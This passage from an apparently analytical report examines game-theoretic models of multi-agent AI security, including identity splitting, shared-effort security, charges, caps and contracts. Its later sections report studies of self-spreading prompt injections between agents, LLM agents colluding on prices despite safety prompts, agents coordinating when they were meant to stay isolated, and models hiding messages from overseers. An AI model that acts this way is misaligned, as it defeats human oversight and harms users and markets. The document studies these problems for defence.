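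An identity check would therefore have to establish who benefits from each agent's work. Proof that each agent has its own account, credentials or code is not enough, since one principal's nine agents could have all of these. Nine copies of one program that serve nine unrelated people are not a split in this sense. The check would also have to remain valid over time, because a principal could rent accounts from others who had already passed it.

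An operator that knew which agents belonged to the same principal could limit each principal instead of each agent. If all of a principal's agents shared a limit of 10 requests, splitting would bring no gain. Without that knowledge, the operator could charge for each identity. A second agent raises the principal's payoff by 65, and further agents add less on average, so a charge above 65 would make splitting unprofitable. But if the charge also applied to first identities, an honest agent would lose about two thirds of the 100 it earns.

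## Security effort, charges and limits

Charging for identities protects the service from its own users. Agents may also need protection from outside attackers, and they often have to provide it themselves. One agent's protective work can change the others' risk, so choosing how much to do is a game, and in some cases an aggregative one.

### The sum, the smallest effort and the greatest effort

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) distinguishes three ways individual efforts can combine, using city walls as an example. The strength of a single wall may depend on the sum of the builders' efforts. If the wall's height varies, the city's safety depends on the lowest point, and so on the smallest effort (the "weakest link"). If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the greatest effort (the "best shot").

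Suppose three agents, A, B and C, depend on the same system. Each gains 144 if the system survives an attack. The probability of survival is F/(1 + F), where F is their combined effort in hours. Each hour of effort reduces A's payoff by 4, B's by 9 and C's by 36. Working alone, A would stop after 5 hours, when the marginal gain, 144/(1 + F)², falls to 4. B would stop after 3 hours and C after 1.

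| What counts | Hours worked by A, B, C at equilibrium | Chance of survival | Payoffs of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5, 0, 0 | 83% | 100, 120, 120 |
| Smallest effort | Any equal number from 0 to 1; at best 1, 1, 1 | 50% at best | 68, 63, 36 at best |
| Greatest effort | 5, 0, 0 | 83% | 100, 120, 120 |
| Greatest effort, second equilibrium | 0, 3, 0 | 75% | 108, 81, 108 |

When security depends on the agents' total effort, A does all the work, and B and C free-ride, benefiting without contributing. A still works too little because it ignores the others' gains. The joint payoff would be highest if A worked 9.4 hours.

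When the smallest effort counts, no agent can free-ride, since an agent that does nothing reduces the combined effort to zero. But no agent has a reason to do more than the least active one, so C's high cost limits all three. The joint payoff would be highest at about 2 hours each. Compared with 1 hour each, A and B would together gain 34 and C would lose 11, so A and B could afford to pay C for the extra work.

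In the greatest-effort case, the agent that does the work isn't always the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. In the example, if B works 3 hours, A earns 108 by doing nothing and only 100 by taking over, so B can end up doing the work even though its cost is more than twice A's. Varian treats this case as equivalent to the sum, with only the agent that has the highest ratio contributing. That holds if the costs are further apart. If B's cost were 16 per hour, B would work only 2 hours, and A would take over because it would earn 100 that way and 96 by free-riding.

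A backup can therefore make a system less safe. Without B, A would work 5 hours and the system would survive 83% of attacks, but with B available it may survive 75%. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) likewise finds that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because of free-riding.

The order of moves also matters. If security depends on total effort and the others can see what A does, A can move first, do nothing and leave B to work 3 hours. Varian therefore advises letting the agent with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first. If security depends on the smallest effort, letting agents see earlier moves helps, because the only remaining equilibrium is the best one, in which everybody works 1 hour.

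### Whether a minimum or a maximum is an aggregate

The sum of efforts is an aggregate under every definition, but the smallest and greatest efforts are aggregates only under some. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* starts from a definition that allows any function of all the actions, so both qualify. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* requires a strictly increasing function of a sum in which each term strictly increases with one player's action, which excludes both. If the efforts are 1, 2 and 3 hours, raising the 2 to 2.5 would increase any such function but would not change the minimum or the maximum.

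A list of sums, as in *The Use of Symmetry for Models with Variable-size Variables*, can represent both the minimum and the maximum, but the list gets longer as the population grows.

The more serious problem for security is that Cummings and colleagues require bounded influence. One agent can lower the smallest effort from 1 to 0 in a population of any size. The results for large populations that depend on bounded influence therefore don't cover a system in which one careless agent lets the attacker in.

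### When protection pays only if others have it

An attack can also reach an agent through other agents. Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) studies protection that stops direct attacks but not those that arrive through others. Its main example is an airline that screens the bags it checks in but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred twice.

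In their numerical example, an unprotected agent has a 0.2 probability of losing 1,000 to a direct attack and a 0.1 probability of passing an attack on to the other agent. A second attack on the same agent does no further damage. Protection costs 185. The table gives each agent's expected cost.

| | B is protected | B is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| **A is protected** | A 185, B 185 | A 285, B 200 |
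| **A is unprotected** | A 200, B 285 | A 280, B 280 |

Protection is worth 200 to A if B is protected, but only 180 if B is unprotected, because an attack through B may cause the same loss anyway. After paying for protection, A is 15 better off in the first case and 5 worse off in the second. There are therefore two equilibria, one with both agents protected and one with neither.

The effect is much stronger in a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. In Kunreuther and Heal's model of this case, protection is worth 200 × 0.9<sup>k</sup> to an agent if k of the others are unprotected. With nine agents, that is 200 if all the others are protected and 86 if none are. Suppose protection costs 140. If everybody buys it, each agent pays 140. If nobody does, each has an expected loss of 656, but no agent gains by buying protection alone.

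An agent gains from protection if at most three others are unprotected, but not if four are. Protection is worth 146 to the agent when three others are unprotected and 131 when four are. So if five agents commit to protection, the other four gain by following, and the first five then have no reason to give it up. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling Interdependent Risks*, call the smallest group that can tip the rest the minimum critical coalition, and show that it is also the cheapest such group. In the example, an operator that recruited five agents one at a time, paying each just enough to join, would spend about 163.

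A fine of slightly more than 54 for being unprotected would also work, because it makes protection the best choice whatever the others do. Once everybody complies, nobody pays the fine, whereas a subsidy of the same size for all nine agents would cost the operator about 485. With 99 agents, protection is worth less than 0.01 to an agent if nobody else has it, so the fine would have to cover almost the entire cost of protection. In the airline version, protection remains worth at least 180 however many airlines are unprotected, because a bomb can explode only once.

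The network game is aggregative, because only the number of unprotected agents matters, and it has strategic complements, meaning that protection is worth more to an agent when more of the others have it. Vaccination, by contrast, is worth most when few others have it, because a vaccine also stops infections that come from other people. If protection in the nine-agent example blocked every route of attack, it would be worth 656 when nobody else had it and 200 when everybody else did. The value of protection therefore depends on which routes it blocks as well as on how many agents have it.

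### Defence against a botnet

A botnet is a network of computers that a criminal controls through malicious software. *Mean-field-game model for Botnet defense in Cyber-security* (Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan, 2015) models how the owners of a very large number of computers respond to this threat. Each computer is either defended or undefended, and either infected or healthy. Healthy computers can be infected by direct attacks or by other computers that are already infected. Owners can decide at any time to switch the defence on or off. They pay a fee while it is on and suffer a loss while their computer is infected.

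In a stationary solution, the owners' strategy is the best one given the share of infected computers, and it also produces that share. If owners can switch much faster than the infection spreads, up to four such solutions may exist, all stable. In each, owners keep the defence on always, never, only while their computers are healthy, or only while their computers are infected. At certain threshold prices for the defence, the number of solutions changes abruptly.

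For example, suppose computers recover at a rate of 1 per day, defended or not. Direct attacks infect undefended healthy computers at a rate of 1.8 per day and defended ones at 0.2, and other computers add 1.6 times the infected share to both rates. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan's formulas then give these solutions:

| Daily fee as a share of the daily loss from infection | What owners do | Infected share |
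|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Defend while healthy | 50% |
| 40% to 44% | Either of the two | 50% or 75% |
| Above 44% | Never defend | 75% |

Raising the fee from 43% to 45% could therefore increase the infected share from half to three quarters, and lowering the fee again might not bring the share back down. This is a conjecture, because the proof of stability keeps the owners' strategy fixed. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan leave open whether a population that keeps adjusting its strategy would stay near a stationary solution. The stationary analysis also holds the attacker's effort constant.

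As in the airline example, this defence stops only direct attacks, so there are two solutions in the middle range. If it mainly stopped infection from other computers, there would be a range of fees with no solution in which all owners follow the same definite strategy. *Corruption and botnet defense* (Kolokoltsov and Malafeyev, 2016) allows several competing defence systems and finds a single stable solution when infection between computers is weak, owners switch quickly and one system has a clear cost advantage.

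### Charging for requests

Zhu and Başar (2024), in *Revisiting Game-Theoretic Control in Socio-Technical Networks*, divide a designer's tools into information, incentives and network structure. A charge is an incentive. In the shared service, where nine self-interested agents waste 64% of their possible joint payoff, the operator could charge t per request. An agent's payoff is then x × (100 − X − t), and its backward reply is 100 − t − X. The nine replies add up to the total if

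9 × (100 − t − X) = X, which gives X = 0.9 × (100 − t).

The joint payoff is highest at X = 50, so the right charge is t = 100 − 50/0.9, or about 44.4. Each agent then sends about 5.6 requests. The charge equals the harm that one more request does to the other eight agents, because they send about 44.4 requests in total and each of those requests loses 1 in value. *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* (2019) studies more generally when prices can enforce a target load, including in aggregative games.

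The agents benefit from the charge only if the operator returns the revenue to them. Each agent's requests are worth 278, but it pays 247 for them and keeps 31, less than the 100 it earned without a charge. If each agent receives a ninth of the revenue, it recovers a ninth of its own payments, which weakens the incentive, so the charge must be 50 to have the same effect.

A hostile agent that doesn't care about money ignores the charge. If it sends 55 requests, each honest agent's best response is (100 − 44.4 − 55)/9, or about 0.06 requests, compared with 5 without the charge. The charge thus drives out the honest agents and leaves the service to the attacker. If the attacker pays its bill of 2,444, the operator can compensate the eight honest agents with about 300 each, but if it uses a stolen account, there may be no money to share.

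### Capping requests

An enforced cap of 5.6 requests per agent also brings the total to 50, without any payments. The operator's software rejects requests above the cap, so the limit holds whatever an agent wants. Every honest agent would like to send more, so it sends the maximum. A hostile agent can send no more than that, which leaves each honest agent with 278.

The cap fails if the attacker can create identities. With ten identities, it can send 55.6 requests, and the honest agents' payoffs fall to 24 each. The charge is more robust to splitting requests across identities, because the charge per request is the same under any identity. If every agent responds to the charge, the total stays below 55.6 for any number of agents, but a principal can still gain at the others' expense by splitting.

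An operator can also combine the charge with a looser cap. With a charge of 44.4 and a cap of 20, a hostile agent at the cap raises the total only to 51.6. Each honest agent's requests are then worth 191 before charges, compared with 79 under the cap alone.

### What the designer must know

| Tool | What the designer must know | What the designer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per request | How the value of a request depends on the total, and roughly how many agents there are | Count requests and collect payment |
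| Cap per agent | The best total and the number of agents | Block requests and tell who is behind each identity |
| Fine for being unprotected | The cost of protection and its value when nobody else has it | Check whether each agent is protected |
| Liability for losses | What a failure costs each agent | Trace the failure to the agent responsible |
| Required level of effort | Every agent's costs and benefits | Measure each agent's effort |

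The charge still works well if the operator misjudges the number of agents. If it is set for nine agents and there are 99, the total is 55 and the joint payoff is still 99% of the maximum. Misjudging the payoffs matters more. The table shows the joint payoff, as a percentage of the maximum, when the operator believes that a request is worth 100 on an empty service but the true value is different. Without any tool, it would be 36% in every row.

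| True value on an empty service | Best total | Total with a charge of 44.4 | Total with a cap of 5.6 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0 (0%) | 36 (36%) |
| 60 | 30 | 14 (72%) | 50 (56%) |
| 80 | 40 | 32 (96%) | 50 (94%) |
| 150 | 75 | 95 (93%) | 50 (89%) |

The charge does better than the cap over most of this range, but it shuts the service down if requests are worth less than the operator charges for them.

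The operator can avoid this estimate by charging each agent, for every request, an amount equal to the number of requests the others send. If a request is worth v on an empty service, an agent's marginal payoff becomes v − 2X, which is zero at the best total whatever v is. The operator needs to know only how much one request lowers the value of another. But this charge is even more vulnerable to an attacker that ignores money. If v is 100 and a hostile agent sends 55 requests, the honest agents send none.

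Mistakes about the cost of protection have milder effects. If the operator thinks protection in the nine-agent network costs 120 when it costs 140, it will set the fine at about 34 instead of 54. The equilibrium without protection still exists, but two committed agents instead of five are now enough to tip the others.

For the three agents who protect a common system, the right form of liability depends on how their efforts combine. If security depends on the sum of their efforts, Varian would make the agent with the lowest cost pay for the others' losses. Here that is A, who would owe 288 after a failure and would therefore work the optimal 9.4 hours. If security depends on the smallest effort, this is not enough in general, and Varian proposes a negligence rule, under which an agent pays for the others' losses only if it has done less than a required amount. If the requirement is about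 2 hours, C meets it as long as the others do. But if the designer underestimates C's costs and requires 4 hours, C still complies to avoid liability and ends up with a payoff of −29. The joint payoff is then 150, less than the 167 the agents could reach without any rule by working 1 hour each.

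## The argument for aggregative games as a foundation of multi-agent security

A designer who sets a charge, a cap or a fine needs a model of how agents react to one another. In the examples so far, that model has been an aggregative game. A more ambitious proposal is to make aggregative games the foundation of multi-agent security, so that designers would use the theory of these games to derive defences for AI agents of every kind.

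### Where the proposal comes from

No author appears to have published the whole argument. Its parts exist separately, in work with different aims.

Research funders have described the need for a foundation of multi-agent security. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, asks for models that predict how a population's capabilities and volatility vary with its size, diversity and pattern of connections. Its call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, also requests ways to evaluate resilience to "adversarial sub-populations", but does not mention aggregative games. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise wants to know how the properties of individual agents produce population-level outcomes (*The Science of Agent Networks*). On a companion page, *Multi-Agent Security*, it asks which vulnerabilities multi-agent systems have that single agents lack.

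Control engineers supply the tool. They use aggregative games to coordinate the charging of electric cars, heating and cooling loads, and traffic on shared networks. The results on faulty, hostile and lying agents in earlier sections add a theory of resilience. But a result about a hundred car chargers doesn't automatically apply to programs that write e-mails and run code. To carry it over, the proposal needs five premises:

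1. AI agents affect one another mainly through shared quantities, such as prices, loads or the average opinion.
2. No single agent or coordinated group dominates those quantities.
3. Agents respond to incentives roughly as the model assumes.
4. Analysts can compute the equilibria, or agents can learn them, in large populations.
5. The security properties that matter are properties of the aggregate.

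These premises have to hold in only some systems for aggregative games to be a useful tool. The games can be a foundation only if the premises hold in most of the systems defenders care about, or if the theory offers a repair where they fail.

### Shared quantities and particular messages

Financial markets are the clearest case of programs that interact through shared quantities. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times the previous day's level. Researchers later concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but did not cause it. The programs did not need to exchange messages, because prices and trading volumes gave each of them enough information about what the others were doing.

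Even when agents interact only in pairs, a summary of the population can predict their behaviour. In 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name. The population settled on a common name without central direction, and a minority that always used a different name could overturn that choice.

A much cruder model shows how this can happen. Suppose that in every round each honest agent meets five random members of a large population and adopts the name that most of them used. Everybody starts with name A, except for a share p that always uses B. If s is the current share of B users, an honest agent meets a majority of them with probability

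f(s) = 10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵,

and the share in the next round is p + (1 − p)f(s). If p is 15%, the share of B users stops growing at about 20%. If p is 17%, it grows until everybody uses B. An analyst can predict this from s alone, without knowing who met whom. The threshold does depend on how agents decide, however. With three meetings per round instead of five, it falls from between 15% and 17% to about 11%.

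Messages are harder to summarise than names. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that should have worked in isolation but coordinated by messaging each other. Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that messages can also carry an attack, because compromised agents can pass on malicious plain-text instructions that copy themselves through the population. In the same year, Gu and colleagues showed that one manipulated image could infect up to a million agents in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the population. For example, if the number of infected agents doubles every round, one infected agent becomes a million in 20 rounds.

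The infected share is enough to predict the spread if agents contact each other at random, but not if they contact each other through fixed links. Suppose one of nine agents is infected and infects all its contacts in every round. The infection takes four rounds to reach every agent if they are linked in a ring, but only one round if the infected agent is a hub with links to all the others.

Network aggregates address part of this objection because they give each agent its own summary of its neighbours. But in the model of Parise and colleagues, that summary is a weighted average. Analysts can average numbers of requests or strengths of opinion, but an average of two instructions has no meaning. They could reduce each message to a number, such as 1 if malicious and 0 if not, but somebody would first have to identify the malicious messages.

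The content of messages also matters to the defence. In 2025, Peigné and colleagues simulated a chemical research facility with seven language-model agents, one of which spread malicious instructions that could lead to an explosion. Without a defence, the facility avoided an explosion in 76.7% of cases. The researchers "vaccinated" the agents by adding a false memory of having safely refused such an instruction, which raised the figure to 83.3%. A memory in which the agent also warned the others raised it to 90%. The agents accepted about 87% of unusual but harmless requests both before and after vaccination. A model of how many agents are compromised could describe this improvement, but it would not have helped the researchers decide what to write in the memories.

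Information can also degrade without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% per step. The damage depends on how many agents stand between a reader and the original, which can't be inferred from the total number of articles or agents.

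### Many agents that act as one

According to Schmidt Sciences, most multi-agent deployments today are teams controlled by a single actor. Although each agent in such a team may have little influence, its controller can have a great deal. The Mirai botnet, for instance, overwhelmed its targets with hundreds of thousands of poorly secured cameras and routers, none of which could have done much harm alone. Security analysts usually assume the worst case, in which all compromised machines work for one attacker. On that assumption, bounded influence has to hold for every attacker, not just every agent.

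Agents can also act as one without a common owner or any communication if they run on the same or similar language models. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same provider shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even across providers.

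Shared errors limit how much protection a large population offers. Suppose each of n agents misjudges the load by a random amount with the same variance, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of r. The population's average error then varies as much as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents.

| Correlation between two agents' errors | 9 agents count as | 99 agents count as | 999 agents count as |
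|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

However many agents join, they are never equivalent to more than 1/r independent agents, where r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, going from 99 agents to 999 adds the equivalent of less than one independent agent.

Correlation also undermines Kalai's result that equilibria of large games survive changes in the order of play. In his example, each player chooses between two computers and wants both to get its favourite and to match other players' choices. With 999 independent players, the probability that a player regrets its choice after seeing everyone else's was 0.02%. Suppose instead that the players are 333 copies each of three language models, and that all copies of a model have the same favourite. A player regrets its choice if both other models favour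 the other computer, because only a third of the population then chooses the same computer as it does. This has a probability of 25%, and adding more copies hardly changes it.

An analyst can respond by treating each language model as one player. With three models, the game is still aggregative, and the results on existence and uniqueness apply if their other conditions hold. But the guarantees for large populations become too weak to rule anything out. In the example where agents choose between a shared service and their own server, Kearns and Mansour's algorithm limits the gain from deviating to 3τρ plus a small error. With three players of equal influence, τ is 1/3 and ρ is 1, so the limit is at least 1, which is more than any agent could gain.

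Identical agents could earn more than they would in equilibrium. Suppose all nine agents in the shared service run the same program, and each reasons that the others will make the same choice it does. Each then sends the 5.6 requests that maximise the joint payoff, and earns 278 instead of 100. This is a welfare gain in the service, but if the nine agents are firms in Cournot's model, their customers pay 50 instead of 10.

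### Whether AI agents follow their incentives

Experiments with simulated markets have produced similar outcomes. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 charged more than competitive prices, by an amount that varied with harmless-looking changes in the wording of their instructions. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) found that agents could tacitly coordinate to keep prices well above the competitive equilibrium.

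Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested remedies for collusion in simulations of Cournot's model. Language-model agents arrived at collusive prices despite safety instructions in their prompts, which had no measurable effect. Collusion fell under a public set of rules that defined permitted states and moves, and a program that recorded violations and imposed sanctions. This supports one part of the proposal, because the agents changed their behaviour when it had consequences. It counts against another part, because without enforcement they did not play the equilibrium that an analyst would calculate from a single round.

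Standard game theory can explain such behaviour if the agents meet repeatedly. Suppose nine firms each produce 5.6 units, and all of them switch permanently to the equilibrium output of 10 if the total ever exceeds 50. A firm that keeps to this arrangement earns 278 per round. A firm that breaks it earns 772 once and 100 in every later round. Let δ be the value of next round's payoff relative to the same payoff now. Keeping to the arrangement is best if

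278/(1 − δ) ≥ 772 + 100δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least about 0.74. Software agents that meet every minute could easily value the next minute that highly. The firms need only the total to detect a violation, so the aggregate that helps an operator to monitor a market also helps firms to collude in it. And because competition and collusion are both equilibria of the repeated game, the payoffs alone don't determine which one will occur.

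An analyst can also adjust the payoffs to fit the observed behaviour. Suppose each firm acts as if it valued the other firms' profits at a fraction k of its own. Firm i then maximises

x<sub>i</sub>(100 − X) + k(X − x<sub>i</sub>)(100 − X).

This depends only on the firm's own output and the total, so the game is still aggregative. With nine firms, each produces 100/(10 + 8k).

| Weight k on other firms' profits | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
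|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 16.7 | 154 |
| 0.25 | 8.3 | 25 | 208 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 50 | 278 |

The repair adds only one number to the model, the weight k, but the results are sensitive to it. A weight of a quarter is enough to raise the price from 10 to 25. An analyst would have to estimate k from behaviour, and if k changes with the wording of a prompt, as the results of Fish and colleagues suggest it might, an earlier estimate may no longer hold.

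Different models also respond differently to the same incentives. In a 2025 public-goods experiment, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that some conventional language models sustained high levels of cooperation, while models trained to reason at length before answering often contributed little. The reasoning models were closer to the textbook prediction for a single round. But more capable models do not always move toward the textbook prediction, since the pricing agents moved away from the competitive one.

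Some agents also exploit how others respond. Lu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to influence how its opponents learn. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent first taught a simple learner to cooperate, then alternated between extorting it and defecting outright. The agent earned more than it would have from mutual cooperation. In the shared service, the stubborn agent that sends 55 requests profits in much the same way, because the others adapt to it.

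The most serious difficulty for security is that an attacker can change an agent's goals. The models in earlier sections assign each agent a fixed payoff function, but a language-model agent that reads a malicious web page may abandon its owner's task and follow the attacker's instructions. A modeler can treat such an agent as hostile from then on, and the results on fault tolerance give some idea of what a given number of hostile agents can do. But those results take that number as an input, when in practice it depends on the attacker's messages.

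### Finding an equilibrium in a large population

The premise about computation has the strongest mathematical support of the five. In well-behaved games, agents can reach the equilibrium with simple rules and limited information, as earlier sections showed. These guarantees apply when agents follow the rules.

That condition is hard to meet where a game is needed. If one organisation runs every agent, it can install a rule that converges, but it could also tell the agents what to do without using a game. When the agents have different owners, a game is the right model, but nobody can impose the rule. The mediator of Cummings and colleagues addresses this by making its advice worth following, but the guarantee becomes informative only once there are roughly a billion agents. A manufacturer can still install the rule for everyone where owners buy the same device with the same software, as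 with car chargers. This is less reliable for general-purpose AI agents, because their owners can change the agents' behaviour with a one-sentence instruction.

Independent controllers sometimes fail to settle. Several heating and cooling controllers in one building may alternate between heating and cooling as each responds to the others, much as nine agents overshoot when they all react to the same published load. In 2023, Guittoum and colleagues published simulations of smart buildings and industrial equipment in which uncoordinated controllers accounted for 25% to 45% of energy waste and faults, without any attacker.

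Schmidt Sciences lists three remedies for volatile networks: circuit breakers, changes to how closely agents act in step, and limits on how often agents may act. Aggregative games can help calculate how strict such controls should be. Suppose the operator of the shared service lets no agent change its number of requests by more than 1 per minute. If nine agents all start at 10.5 requests and react at the same moment, they alternate between 9.5 and 10.5. Without the limit, they would eventually swing between 0 and 50. With 99 agents, the equilibrium is 1 request each, and agents that start at 1.5 alternate between 0.5 and 1.5. The total then swings between about 50 and 149, and each agent loses about 24 per minute on average. So a limit that almost removes the problem for nine agents is far too loose for 99. An operator can work this out in advance from the payoff formula and the number of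 agents.

### What a total can reveal about security

A total can express a security property only if any two situations with the same total both have the property or both lack it. Information security has three traditional goals: availability (legitimate users can reach a service), integrity (nobody alters data undetected) and confidentiality (only authorised people see the data).

Availability passes the test in the shared service, because the load determines how much a request is worth. This includes attacks in which many machines flood a target with traffic. Integrity fails the test, since an attacker can replace one correct record with one false record and leave every count unchanged. Confidentiality also fails, because a leaked record may add only one ordinary message to the traffic. The total also cannot help an investigator identify who carried out an attack, because it contains no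 names.

Collusion is a less clear case. Motwani and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, even from equally capable overseers. Some methods of hiding messages are undetectable in principle, so reading the agents' conversations may not be enough to detect collusion. An observer could look for its effects instead. If nine firms without production costs charge 50, an observer who knows that competition would produce a price of 10 has good reason to suspect a cartel. But nine honest competitors that each pay 44.4 per unit in costs would also charge 50. The observer therefore needs to know the firms' costs to identify a cartel from the price, and colluding firms would have reason to overstate them.

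Rewriting agents' messages to remove hidden content can make the agents much less successful at their task. Teams of agents programming simple games succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts when their messages were left unchanged. They succeeded in 4 when another model first paraphrased each message, and in 3 when the paraphrase took the context into account. Paraphrasing also failed to remove some hidden channels.

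Limits on an aggregate can at least slow a leak that nobody can detect. An agent that hides 8 bits in each message and sends ten messages per minute can leak a 256-bit encryption key in 3.2 minutes. A limit of one message per minute extends this to 32 minutes, which may be long enough for the operator to replace the key on a regular schedule. The same limit would protect a large database much better, since it takes far longer to copy. This defense works without identifying the hostile agent, but it requires a hard limit on what the agent can send, and the equilibrium of a game adds nothing to the protection.

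### Other candidates for a foundation

Security researchers have several ways to model an intelligent attacker. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender first commits to a strategy, and an attacker observes it and responds. Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, and loses 10 if the first is attacked while unguarded and 5 if the second is. If the guard always stays at the first target, the attacker chooses the second and the defender loses 5. If the guard picks the first target with probability 2/3, the expected loss is about 3.3 wherever the attacker strikes, which is the best the defender can do.

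This model describes an attacker that chooses its target, whereas most results on aggregative games treat hostile actions as a given disturbance or guard against the worst of them. Most work on it, however, considers a single defender. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, by Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, extends it to several defenders who protect the same targets but value them differently, such as agencies that patrol one area. The number of defenders is still typically small, and the model is not meant to describe thousands of agents that are each a potential victim and a potential attacker.

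A stochastic game adds a state that changes over time in response to the players' actions and to chance. It can model an intrusion spreading from one machine to the next, which a single total can't represent. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines. If each machine is either healthy or compromised, nine machines have 512 possible states and 99 have more than 10<sup>29</sup>. If all machines are alike and equally connected, only the number of compromised machines matters, which leaves 10 states for nine machines and 100 for 99. An aggregate can therefore make a stochastic game manageable, but this simplification fails if one particular machine holds the customer records.

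*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) reviews a wider set of models for cyber conflict, including signalling games, in which a player with private information sends messages that may be deceptive, and Bayesian games, in which players are uncertain about each other's types. The paper then builds language models' reasoning into the players. Zhu and Başar similarly use Stackelberg games, mechanism design and dynamic games for different parts of a system, so neither work bases its whole theory on a single class of games.

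Formal security definitions, by contrast, make no assumptions about what agents want. Noninterference, for example, requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe. If one of a company's agents reads customer records and another sends e-mail, the outgoing e-mails must be the same whatever the records contain. Checking this requires comparing what would happen with different records, so no summary of a single run is enough. Joint differential privacy, which an earlier section used to protect agents' payoff functions from one another, is a similar but weaker requirement that allows a small effect and limits its size.

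Some recent defences for AI agents put this approach into practice. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to plan a task from the user's request and another, which has no access to tools, to read untrusted data. A conventional program tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses before they happen. In a standard test, this stopped nearly all attempts to hijack an agent through malicious text, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Extending such protection to many interacting agents is still an open problem. Abdelnabi and colleagues, also in 2025, put filters between a travel-planning agent and the agents it talked to. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, and attacks that deleted calendar entries fell from 45% to zero. Both defences deal with the content of messages, where aggregative games are weakest.

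### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, has reconsidered how central game theory should be to its programme on secure coordination between AI agents. It published the first version of the programme's plan, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2025), in November 2025. The second version, dated 10 February 2026, removed "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar of the research agenda and added "Foundations of Generative Security", which concerns agents that design security protocols themselves. The change shows that a major programme found another organising idea more useful. However, the list of changes gives no specific reason, and the plan still has an appendix called "Agentic Game Theory", so the decision is weak evidence about the merits of game theory in general, and weaker still about aggregative games.

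ARIA has backed the programme with nearly £50 million, divided between an arena for competitions, open-source tools and fundamental research. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice about the funding, lists three focus areas for the research: formal AI security, the design and verification of protocols, and ways to anchor trust in physical devices. The plan aims for coordination that works even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents", so it relies less than a game-theoretic model does on agents responding sensibly to incentives.

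ARIA's plan relies largely on contracts in a broad sense, which agents would enforce through cryptography or secure hardware. Suppose each of the nine agents in the shared service could sign a contract that binds it to send 5.6 requests if all the others sign too, and 10 otherwise. Each agent earns 278 if everybody signs, and an agent that refuses earns 100, so signing is the best choice when all the others sign. The operator then needs neither a charge nor a cap.

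A single hostile agent can prevent the agreement by refusing to sign. The other eight could still bind themselves to a total of 50 requests. The ninth would then do best by sending 25, and each of the eight would earn 156, which is more than the 100 they would earn without an agreement. But the ninth would earn 625, so every agent would prefer to be the one that stays out. Cryptography can guarantee that agents keep an agreement, but predicting who will join requires analyzing their payoffs.

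The same division of labour appears when agents want to know the total load without revealing their own requests. Suppose three agents send 10, 8 and 12 requests. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it modulo 100. The first might use 37, 85 and 88, the second 62, 15 and 31, and the third 4, 71 and 37. Each agent keeps one part and gives one to each of the others. One agent then holds 37, 62 and 4, another 85, 15 and 71, and the third 88, 31 and 37. They add their parts modulo 100 and announce 3, 71 and 56, which add up to the correct total of 30 modulo 100. No agent learns more about the others' requests than the total reveals. However, an agent can still split a false number, and whether it gains by doing so depends on the game.

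ARIA has kept some interest in this overlap. Its *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an exploratory project in which Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa studied whether language-model agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow game-theoretic protocols. In that work, the agents use game theory to reach agreements with particular partners, rather than researchers using it to explain how a whole population behaves.
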